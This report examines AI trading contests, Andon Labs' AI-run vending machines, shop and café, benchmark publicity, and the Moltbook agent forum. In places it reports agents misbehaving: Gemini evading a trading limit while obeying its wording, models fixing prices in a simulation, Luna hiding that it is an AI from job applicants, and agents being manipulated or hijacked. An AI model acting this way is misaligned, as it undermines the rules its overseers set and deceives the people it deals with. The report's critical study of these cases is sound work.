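One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's trades shows how much leverage mattered. On 19 October, with $10,259 in its account, Claude used 20-fold leverage to bet about $67,000 on bitcoin rising from $108,026 to $111,000. It then chose to hold 443 times in a row. Almost 16 hours after the bet, bitcoin reached the target and the position closed automatically. The price had risen by less than 3%, but the trade earned about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of the account. If bitcoin had dropped 1.5%, to the price at which Claude planned to cut its loss, the account would have shrunk by about 10%.

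### Results and headlines

| Model | After three days | 27 October | Final result, 3 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | Not reported | +108% | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +42% | +126% | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +25% | +23% | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | +38% | +14% | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −33% | −57% | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | −28% | Nearly −60% | −62.7% |

Together the models lost $16,829, or 28% of the money they started with.

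News reports give different final balances for some models. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) put Claude's at $5,799, a loss of 42%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reported a loss of $3,081, which leaves $6,919. That matches the 30.81% loss in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a later review of the contest. ForkLog also noted that its figures differed from those on the contest's website. Claude's loss was almost certainly about 31%.

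The lead changed several times, and reporters announced a winner at each stage. After three days, Protos published *DeepSeek outperforms Grok, Claude in AI crypto trading contest*. Another early report, Digital Watch's *DeepSeek dominates AI crypto trading challenge*, was based on a gain of just over 10%. By 23 October Qwen had passed DeepSeek, and ShiZhen AI, in *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%*, credited the difference to trading frequency and risk control. DeepSeek was back in front on 27 October. The next day, with almost a week of trading left, Slashdot published *China's DeepSeek and Qwen AI Beat US Rivals In Crypto Trading Contest*.

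Then the market turned, and DeepSeek lost more than half its account in the last week. Qwen "pulled ahead at the very end", according to Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* treated the result as a victory for a Chinese company, while Protos concluded that language models can't trade crypto. Qwen won, but 17 days of trading were too few to show that it was the best trader or that the others were bad ones.

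### How much was luck?

Suppose six equally skilled traders, none with any real advantage, bet on cryptocurrencies whose prices typically move by 3% a day. Each holds positions worth three times its account, so the account typically moves by 9% a day. Random daily moves partly cancel out, which means that the typical total grows with the square root of the number of days. Over 17 days it comes to 9% × √17, or about 37%. Among six random draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest are on average 2.53 standard deviations apart. The expected gap between the best and worst trader is therefore

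2.53 × 3 × 3% × √17 ≈ 94 percentage points

The actual gap between Qwen and GPT-5 was 85 points, so traders with no difference in skill could easily have produced it.

The calculation makes two rough assumptions: that each trader's exposure was about three times its account, and that the traders' results were independent. Exposure varied widely. On 20 October Claude's open positions were worth 7.4 times its account, but Qwen held no positions for much of the season, according to Sina. The results were probably not independent either, because the models traded the same six cryptocurrencies, which tend to rise and fall together. The four models in profit on 27 October each lost between 41% and 54% of their accounts in the following week, which suggests that they had made similar bets.

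| Average exposure | Expected gap, independent results | Expected gap, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 63 points | 44 points |
| Threefold | 94 points | 66 points |
| Fourfold | 125 points | 89 points |

Bets in opposite directions would widen the gap instead. The bell curve is also a simplification, since crypto prices sometimes jump and a trader can't lose more than the account holds. Still, the observed gap of 85 points is unremarkable under most of these assumptions. Even with threefold exposure and a correlation of 0.5, the gap would typically vary by about 22 points from one contest to the next.

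The models may still have differed in skill, but the contest was too short to tell. Investors often judge a trader by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much returns vary. Even a trader with an annual ratio of 2, which is excellent, would need about a year of results to rule out luck at the usual 95% standard.

The overall loss is also weaker evidence of poor trading than it looks. According to Protos, Qwen paid $1,654 in fees and Gemini $1,331. A trader who bet at random and paid similar fees would expect to lose roughly 15%. With threefold exposure, the average of six independent results would typically differ from that expected loss by 15 percentage points, so random trading could plausibly produce the average loss of 28%.

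Ross (2025) tested the luck explanation in *Zero alpha* by simulating random trades in the same cryptocurrencies, with similar leverage and frequency. About 10% of the simulated traders did as well as the best model had done by the middle of the season. Among six independent random traders, at least one would do that well 47% of the time.

The evidence for a contrast between Chinese and American models is not much stronger. If the final order were random, the two Chinese models would take the top two places one time in 15. That might deserve attention if someone had predicted it, but people noticed the pattern only after trading began, and they could have noticed many other patterns instead.

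### Trading habits and small changes of wording

The contest gave better evidence about how the models traded. Each model made thousands of decisions, which Nof1 could compare with those from several trial runs before the launch. Nof1 found that Claude rarely bet on falling prices, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini did so much more often. Qwen consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's or Gemini's. Qwen also reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but confidence seemed unrelated to results.

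During the season, Gemini made 238 trades, compared with 43 for Qwen and 38 for Claude. Protos reported that Azhang said the models' consistent biases amounted to "something like an investing 'personality'". Ross suspected that the biases reflected only each model's tendency to favour certain words.

The models' habits depended partly on their instructions. In its trials, Nof1 found the models "highly sensitive to seemingly trivial prompt changes." Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read the list in the opposite order, even when a note explained the order, and so mistook a rising market for a falling one or vice versa. When the instructions used both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, some models hesitated to trade.

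In another trial, Nof1 allowed a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to hold no more than three times in a row. The model's reasoning included a complaint about the limit. It then used a command meant for changing its trading plan, gave a neutral justification, and went back to holding. This obeyed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose, which would be a serious fault in trading because the business has so many rules.

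Nof1 also changed the instructions to improve results. In early runs the models made many small trades and fees wiped out their gains, so Nof1 required exit plans, encouraged fewer and larger bets, and introduced leverage. This probably helped with fees, but large bets with borrowed money also made the final ranking depend more on luck.

Even with identical instructions, the comparison may be unfair, because wording that suits one model may confuse another. A commenter on Slashdot suggested that the harness might have favoured the Chinese models by accident. Nof1 could have checked for this by running each model with several versions of the instructions, and it planned to test several prompts in parallel the next season.

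### Season 1.5

The second contest, which Nof1 called Season 1.5, ran for two weeks from 20 November 2025. Eight models traded contracts that followed the prices of American technology shares, such as Tesla and Nvidia, and of a Nasdaq index. They competed under four sets of rules, with a fresh $10,000 for each model in each contest, or $320,000 in all:

- New Baseline added no special restrictions.
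- Monk Mode required strict limits on losses.
- Situational Awareness let models see their rivals' balances and ranks.
- Max Leverage loosened the limits on borrowing.

The models lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable, according to a Bloomberg report published by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20, a new model from xAI, did best, gaining 34.59% in the Situational Awareness contest and an average of 12.11% across all four contests. Its average gain in the other three was therefore under 5%. Gemini 3 Pro led after the first day, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off*.

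Qwen won Season 1 with only 43 trades, but within a month it had made 1,418 in Situational Awareness, where Grok 4.20 made 158. This change makes it hard to explain Qwen's Season 1 win by its patience.

Other habits did carry over. Azhang told Bloomberg that Claude still mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini would also bet on falling ones, and Qwen readily used high leverage. The models' preferences for one direction or for large bets therefore seem more stable than how often they trade. But Nof1 had changed the assets, the rules and some of the models at the same time, so it is hard to say what caused any one difference.

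The four sets of rules improved on Season 1 because they let Nof1 compare the same model under different conditions. But the 32 results are much less informative than they sound, because they all came from the same two weeks and the same few shares. One sharp fall in technology stocks could have spoiled most of them. Nof1 would need to repeat each contest in different markets to learn whether, for example, Grok 4.20 really traded better when it could see its rivals.

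### Eleven other contests, and some different tests

Similar contests soon followed Alpha Arena. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle and co-founded the data company YipitData, tracked 11 trading contests between AI models. According to ThinkAdvisor, every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

The first finding is easy to misread because an organiser can nearly always announce a winning AI trader, even if none has any skill. If each of eight independent traders has a 30% chance of making a profit, at least one will do so 94% of the time. The median is a better guide, but a fair judgement would also need a baseline, such as buying the same assets and holding them, because the same return may be poor in a rising market and good in a crash.

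Rising share prices probably explain some of the better results. In a 2026 stock-picking contest run by the company Rallies AI, ChatGPT was far ahead, and Grok and Claude had gained 20% to 50%. Value the Markets' *AI Models Compete in Stock Picking Contest with Surprising Outcomes* attributed ChatGPT's lead to large stakes in a few AI-related companies whose shares had nearly doubled. Someone who wasn't good at picking stocks could have made the same bet.

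*Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes a similar platform from the University of Hong Kong's business school, on which agents using ten families of models trade in live currency markets. A university has less to sell than a trading startup, but the results of a short contest would be just as noisy.

Asking a model for many separate predictions gives more information than watching one account balance. Intelligent Alpha, an investment firm with a fund run by language models, tests whether ten models can predict the direction of companies' earnings estimates when they can read financial filings and search the web. ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, the best result so far. This figure needs a baseline too, because estimates may move mostly in one direction. The firm also has an interest in showing that AI can invest. Still, a model that makes hundreds of predictions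 is much less likely to succeed by luck than one that makes 43 trades.

Results from public contests may also understate what AI can do in finance. Moran thinks the same agents would perform better inside a leading hedge fund, with private research and better systems for carrying out trades. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, knew of no AI trading bot with a lasting advantage. But he pointed out that anyone who found one would have good reason to keep quiet, so "you will not hear about it for a while." Public contests are therefore likely to miss the most successful systems, which is the opposite of the bias in launch videos, where failures tend to be omitted.

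### Who gained from the attention

In its technical post on the first contest, Nof1 warned that "early successes may be the result of luck" and listed small samples and a lack of statistical rigour among the flaws. One of its two stated goals was to move AI research towards real-world tests and away from exam-like ones. It also said it wanted an audience, writing, "Visibility is part of the method here." Anyone could check the trades on Hyperliquid's public records, and Nof1 published the models' reasoning and the data they received, though not its full instructions for Season 1.

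People bet on the contest despite the warnings. The betting site Polymarket took wagers on Season 1's biggest winner and biggest loser, and on whether any model would turn its $10,000 into $50,000. For Season 1.5, one market on whether Grok 4 would win drew 199 traders and $31,000 in bets, according to Struct, a site that tracks such markets.

Cryptocurrency exchanges saw an opportunity in copy trading, which automatically repeats another person's trades in a customer's own account. On 7 November, four days after Season 1 ended, BingX (2025) announced an "AI Arena" with the same six models and the slogan "Watch, Copy, and Win". Bitget (2026) followed in March with AI traders from the company Obside, whose contest it described as a transparent benchmark.

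Exchanges charge fees on trades whether or not the customer profits, so they can gain from a contest in which most models lose. But a customer who started copying DeepSeek's trades at its high point on 27 October would have lost more than half their money in a week.

Nof1 raised $15 million in May 2026. The round's joint leaders were the London hedge fund Karatage and SUI Group, a listed company that holds a reserve of the cryptocurrency SUI. SUI Group invested $3 million. Karatage owns 5.63% of SUI Group, and its founders, Marius Barnett and Stephen Mackintosh, are SUI Group's chairman and chief investment officer. SUI Group said its independent directors had approved the investment unanimously.

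Barnett called AI-driven finance "one of the most compelling opportunities ahead" and said Nof1 aimed to build "the scaffolding and intelligence" for it. SUI Group also said the experiments had drawn more than 50 million views on social media, but did not explain how it counted them. It described the 32 results as covering both seasons, although all came from Season 1.5.

SUI Group said the experiments had "validated Nof1's core thesis" that AI models need specially built training and infrastructure to trade well. The losses are consistent with that thesis but don't establish it, because they show only that general-purpose models did badly with Nof1's harness over a few weeks. Testing the thesis would require a specially trained model to trade against general-purpose ones under the same rules for much longer. Nof1 could have used either result to attract investors, presenting profits as evidence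 that AI can trade or losses as evidence that it needs Nof1's help.

Azhang was open about the commercial aim. Nof1 plans to sell a system that ordinary investors can use to build their own AI trading agents. He told Bloomberg that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need a sophisticated harness and data platform "to even give them a chance".

Nof1 first intends to run Season 2, which it described as close to final before Season 1 had ended. More than a year later, in late November 2026, Sina reported that the season had not begun. Nof1 plans a longer contest with web search, more time for reasoning, and baselines such as buying and holding. These changes would fix several of the earlier faults. It also plans to enter its own models. Nof1 would then be both organiser and competitor, as IBM was when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and would have a product to sell if its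 models won.

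## Andon Labs: AI agents running a vending machine, a shop and a café

Andon Labs is a startup in San Francisco and Stockholm that tests AI agents. It can restart its simulated vending-machine business as often as it likes, whereas Nof1 could not run the same two weeks of trading twice. Andon Labs has also given agents a real vending machine, a shop and a café to run. Its main customers are AI labs that want to know how well their models work unsupervised, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*.

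### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench*, by the company's founders Backlund and Petersson (2025), describes the first version of the simulation. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It searches the web for popular products, emails wholesalers, places orders and sets prices. A second AI agent stands in for a human helper, filling the machine and collecting the cash. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies and estimates how sales of each product depend on its price. A formula then adjusts sales for the weekday, season and weather.

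A run lasts 2,000 messages, or until the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs. For a human baseline, one person who knew nothing about the task played for five hours through a chat window.

| Player | Runs | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | $2,218 | $476 |
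| o3-mini | 5 | $907 | $369 |
| Human | 1 | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | $335 | $266 |

OpenAI's o3-mini beat the person only because it had more time. The person got through 67 simulated days and gained just over $5 a day, while o3-mini kept selling for 86 days on average and gained less than $5 a day. Claude earned far more per day than either, but its results were erratic, and it finished with more than it started with in only three of its five runs. Five runs are too few to show how often it would succeed, since the results are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 23% to 88%.

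The failures usually began with a misunderstanding about deliveries. An agent would read that an order was due on a certain day, try to stock the machine that morning before the goods had arrived, and treat the resulting error as a disaster instead of checking again later. In its shortest run, Claude declared the business closed, then wrote to the FBI to report the $2 fee it was still being charged as a cybercrime. Backlund and Petersson found little connection between the agents' breakdowns and their limited memory filling up. Claude's memory was full after 51 days on average, but its sales continued until day 102.

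Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the harder version that followed. It runs for a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money in the account at the end, and each model still gets five runs. Because the test changed, scores from the two versions can't be compared. Newer models have steadily overtaken older ones on the second version. Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7 was leading by mid-2026, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*.

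Andon has also had models run competing machines on the same street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in this version in August 2026, at $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Andon estimates that a good strategy for a single machine would earn about $63,000 in a year, but this is a calculation and not a result from a person playing the game. The two figures aren't directly comparable because competitors split the customers, but Epoch AI also says that the best models earn only a small fraction of what a skilled human could.

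A high balance can also come from bad conduct. In the August test, the models emailed one another under pseudonyms and coordinated their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price, then sold below it. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs and still underperformed, according to Distill Intelligence. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a newer vending benchmark, points out that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed, so someone has to read the logs to find out.

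### Vending machines in offices and newsrooms

In spring 2025 Anthropic let Andon set up a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the name Claudius, in an experiment Anthropic called Project Vend. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and took requests from employees on Slack. Andon's staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

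Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to sell harmful items. But it ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount even though they made up almost all of its customers. On 31 March it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

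Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius", but also that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because better tools and models could fix most of the mistakes. Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, thought the experiment showed "just how bad AI is at managing things in the real world". The evidence at the time better supported Al-Sibai's reading, because Anthropic's optimism depended on improvements it had not yet tested.

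In a second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a system for tracking customers and better web search, and added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash and an agent that designed merchandise. The Decoder reported that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Weeks with a loss became rare, but several things had changed at once, so it's hard to tell which helped. Cash was lenient, approving about eight requests for refunds or credit for every one it refused.

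By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that agents could pay the company's staff to help with ordering and restocking. The accounts therefore include some of the cost of human help.

A machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom did much worse in December 2025. Reporters talked the agent into giving away its whole stock, and it lost hundreds of dollars. Il Sole 24 Ore's Saporiti calls it the "socialist" vending machine in *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence*. Ordinary customers would not try so hard to deceive a snack machine, so the episode is better evidence about resistance to manipulation than about shopkeeping. Still, no business could let an agent set its prices if any determined customer can manipulate it.

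Journalists at Fortune had less success the following year. About 25 of them tried to break an Andon agent called Vendo, which was buying supplies for a conference in June 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But it coped badly with dozens of simultaneous requests, recording some items as bought when they weren't and then ordering everything the night before the conference.

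At the same conference, Petersson said of the office vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". This is hard to reconcile with Andon's own estimate for Vending-Bench 2 unless the office machine is much easier to run, which it probably is, because its customers work in the building and Andon helps with supplies.

### Andon Market

When Andon opened a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood in April 2026, it said that vending machines had become "too easy" for leading models (Feedbagel, *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*). The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month (The Hustle, *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*). It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the branding, chose the stock, commissioned a mural and hired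 staff.

Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day, SFist (2026) reported. A New York Times article, reprinted as The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), described a shop with no sign, many candles and four copies of a book about mushrooms. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

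By September, Luna had $60,000 left of its $100,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the local news site SFGate who found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. The shop's revenue was far below the cost of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. To buy a root beer, the reporter had to order it from Luna by telephone while a human clerk stood nearby.

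The $40,000 drop does not accurately measure the shop's losses. It includes spending on setup and on stock that is still on the shelves. But a member of staff told Axios that Anthropic and Andon would cover rent and operations for three years. If so, the drop excludes about $37,500 of rent for the first five months, and probably wages.

The staff do more than manual work. One clerk, Felix, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that he almost felt he was running the shop himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the stockroom because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has also mistaken an electrical cover for a loose coaster and keeps asking him to remove it. Felix still called Luna a "decent manager" and said it was flexible about time off.

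By contrast, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says that Luna approved orders, art deals and staff schedules without asking anyone, but turned to "the Board" for problems such as a broken checkout. Both accounts may be accurate, because an agent can make most purchasing decisions while people keep the shop working.

In August an employee lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. Reporters around the world covered it as the first time an AI manager had fired a person. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action. Andon's staff eventually told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in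 charge of human workers* adds that Luna first recommended a formal warning and then dismissal. People at Andon, which formally employs the shop's workers, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Petersson concluded that "a human boss would probably fire them much sooner". Luna was then too quick to replace the employee, recommending a candidate who had missed the first interview.

### The Stockholm café

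Andon's café in Stockholm also opened in April 2026, with a budget of about $21,000. Its agent, called Mona, ran on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and opened accounts with bakeries. Baristas made and served the coffee.

Mona was much worse at ordering. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the oddest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves, on a "Hall of Shame" shelf for customers to see. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), an Andon employee blamed the model's limited memory. Once an old order dropped out of the text the model could read, the model could no longer tell that it had placed the order.

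The mistakes also took up outsiders' time. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back. Mona also often emailed suppliers with the subject line "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change orders. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) objected that these people had never agreed to take part in an experiment, and argued that a person should approve any action that affects them.

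By May the café had sold just over $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to an Associated Press report carried in Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Much of the spending was on one-off setup costs. By July Gemini had lost $6,000 and Andon had replaced it with a GPT model, ZenML says. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days Mona's token costs matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

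The café took in at least $200 a day in its first weeks. Unless the average customer now spends more than $20, sales have since fallen, even though Andon changed the model. The novelty may have worn off.

### Repeated runs and single shops

Vending-Bench gives every model the same starting money and rules, so a difference between two models is meaningful if it is large compared with the spread between runs. The real businesses don't allow this comparison, because Andon has only one shop and one café, in different countries and trades, and it changed the café's model partway through. There is also no human manager running a similar boutique on the same street with the same lease and $100,000 to compare with Luna. New shops often lose money in their first months, so Luna's losses don't show that a person would have done better.

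Publicity affects the results too. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) predicted that most of the shop's income would come from tourists interested in AI, and Andon Market's website advertises the shop's appearance on the front page of the New York Times. An ordinary shop with the same stock would probably sell less. But making customers order by telephone must lose some sales, and profit may not have been a high priority. A member of staff quoted in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) said, "We're not pushing sales."

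The simulation has a different weakness, since a model may realise it is in a simulation and behave differently. The first version was also very orderly. Customers responded to price, choice and the weather but never argued for a discount, and the simulated helper did not ignore instructions or turn up late.

Only a real shop could have shown how an employee behaves towards an AI manager. Before the dismissal, Luna told the late employee to "STOP" when they were about to leave the shop unattended for a second snack run. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna sometimes did not tell job applicants it was an AI, because it judged that saying so would hurt its chances of hiring them. Staff also quietly compensate for the agents' mistakes, which makes the agents look more capable than they otherwise would. At the café, for example, the baristas explained to Mona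 that eggs would probably explode in the high-speed oven.

Andon is trying to combine the two methods with what it calls "digital clones". It copies the state of a real business into a simulation, and a model runs the business from that point. Andon could then test ten models on the same case of a late employee, several times each, to learn whether Luna's long hesitation was typical.

### Safety research and publicity

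Andon says it runs these businesses for the sake of safety. Its founders told Observer that they did not want a chain of AI-run shops but believed that "this future is coming regardless" (*Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). Andon's work has influenced at least one AI company. It was the only outside evaluator with its own section in Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, according to Latent Space's *Reality*.

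In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) of the local news site SFist wrote that the shop had "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool". Barmann admitted that SFist was doing what Andon wanted by "reporting on and amplifying this", but covered the dismissal because ordinary businesses might soon do the same.

In September 2026 Andon began offering Pion, the platform behind its own businesses, to outside organisations as a research preview with a waiting list. Andon says this will allow many more experiments than it could run itself, which may be true. Pion gives agents email, a phone, a browser and access to banking, and Andon describes it as able to run any company "fully autonomously". However, neither the shop nor the café had made a profit, and the shop still relied on staff to correct its AI manager.

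The shops' failures serve both Andon's safety purpose and its commercial one. When an agent orders 3,000 gloves, Andon has a finding about safety and a story that reporters want to tell. By contrast, a failed demonstration would have embarrassed Cognition when it launched Devin.

### Failing agents and ruthless bosses

Stories about the businesses' finances mostly present the agents as hopeless. Landymore's headline in May said that Gemini was "inexorably" driving the café out of business, and Slashdot's in September said that the shop was "losing money fast". The figures are real, but they don't show well how the agents have changed, because Andon moves to a harder business once its agents can manage an easier one. Petersson told Fortune that after six months the office machine was doing so well that "it started to become a bit boring". People who follow the news therefore see one failure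 after another, even if the agents are improving at each task.

Reports of old failures also keep circulating. On 3 November 2026, the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026) gave the café's sales and remaining budget from May as if they were current and said Gemini was still in charge.

Coverage of the dismissal exaggerated Luna's independence. In Israel, *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* ("The Big Nightmare Has Arrived"; פוהורילס, 2026) carried a headline saying that AI no longer just recommends but fires people itself, although Luna had only recommended the dismissal. The article's summary was calmer and concluded that it was too early to do without people. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, has a title implying that the dismissal caused the shop's losses,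 which had begun months earlier. *World's first AI store manager*, on the website of a US radio host, even credited Luna with signing the lease.

These stories could lead one reader to dismiss AI agents and another to fear them, depending partly on how people generalise from failures. Neither reader would learn much about how quickly the agents are improving. The second phase of Project Vend and newer models' results in the simulation are fair evidence that agents are getting better at running vending machines, but the shop and the café show little sign of progress. Petersson nevertheless told Fortune in June that AI might be able to replace the people running a company like Walmart in two years, and those in health care in five. The shop and the café cannot cover their costs, so they don't support such precise dates.

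## How such events reach the public and whether they change beliefs

Reporters could visit Andon's shop and see how few customers it had, but for most AI results they depend on what the developer publishes. Developers once presented their results mainly in peer-reviewed research papers. Press releases and company blog posts have largely replaced these, according to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026).

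### What reporters are given

Baack and colleagues studied the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, released in 2025. The announcements mentioned 231 different benchmarks. Most of these (146, or 63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in only one release. Even the most popular benchmark, a set of competition math problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A reporter who wants to compare new models from two companies may therefore find few tests that both companies mention.

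Companies can also present the same test as measuring different things. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek and Mistral sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI once used it as evidence of "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Developers had at least partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they tested their own models. OpenAI highlighted ten that it had made. A company's own test can be good, but an announcement doesn't show how many other tests the company ran and left out. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety or bias. Companies usually put those results in separate technical documents, which Baack and colleagues did not study and which fewer people read.

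Criticism of a benchmark doesn't necessarily stop companies from using it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only questions. More than 60% of the test's mentions in announcements that year came after the review. The test was new and still spreading, though, so companies might have cited it even more often without the criticism.

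Some information that reporters need comes out long after the announcement they are covering. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its model o3 with a striking score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had agreed with its maker, Epoch AI, to keep the partnership secret until the o3 announcement. It also quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who admitted that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". His interview appeared in January 2026, nine months after Llama 4 launched.

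There is less evidence on how reporters use this material. Baack and colleagues cite the media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who argued in 2024 that AI coverage "tends to be led by industry sources" and that reporters often accept those sources' claims. They also cite a 2026 study of AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo, in which João Magalhães and Rik Smit found less hype than critics expect. Reporters treated AI's impact as inevitable but its direction as disputed.

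Branford and Kraft argue that journalists spread benchmark scores by relying on leaderboards, but their only example is a Forbes article about GPT-4 and the bar exam. Newspapers do repeat claims from press releases, as they did with Eugene Goostman in 2014, but it is much less clear how often they do so without checking.

### Moltbook day by day

Moltbook is an internet forum, modelled on Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote while humans watch. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 and said an AI assistant had written all of its code. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model use a user's files and online accounts and act on a schedule. Many people treated Moltbook as a test of what AI agents would do when left to themselves, although it had no set task or scoring.

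*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 AI agents registered on Moltbook in its first 72 hours. They appeared to debate their own consciousness, found a religion called Crustafarianism and plan a private language. By Friday 30 January, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had called the site "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. ("Takeoff" means a sudden acceleration in AI progress.) Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* noted that the screenshots he was quoting turned out to be fake.

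Enthusiasm peaked that weekend. On Saturday Elon Musk wrote that Moltbook was "the very early stages of the singularity", the predicted point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Fortune (2026) quoted Simon Willison calling it "the most interesting place on the internet right now." A cryptocurrency named MOLT, launched alongside the site, rose more than 1,800% in 24 hours.

The corrections also began on Saturday, when the news site 404 Media reported that an unsecured database let anyone take control of any agent on Moltbook. The security company Wiz had independently found the same flaw. According to the log in Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the company's researchers contacted Schlicht at 21:48 UTC on Saturday, and he had closed the last gap with their help by 01:00 on Sunday. The database had exposed private messages, 35,000 email addresses and the keys to 1.5 million agent accounts. Wiz's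 researchers had also been able to edit a live post.

The Daily Dot reported that on 1 February an X user showed how they had told their own bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reopened on 3 February.

By Monday the coverage had changed. Wiz published its finding that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, called the forum "mostly just a hall of mirrors" and reported that Karpathy now described it as "a dumpster fire". Karpathy worried mainly about security, since a malicious post could instruct agents that had access to their owners' passwords.

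On Tuesday Fortune (2026) reported on three of the most viral Moltbook screenshots, in which agents seemed to be arranging to talk in private. A researcher had linked two of them to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Moltbook might be a passing fad but OpenClaw was not. On 6 February MIT Technology Review called the episode "peak AI theater".

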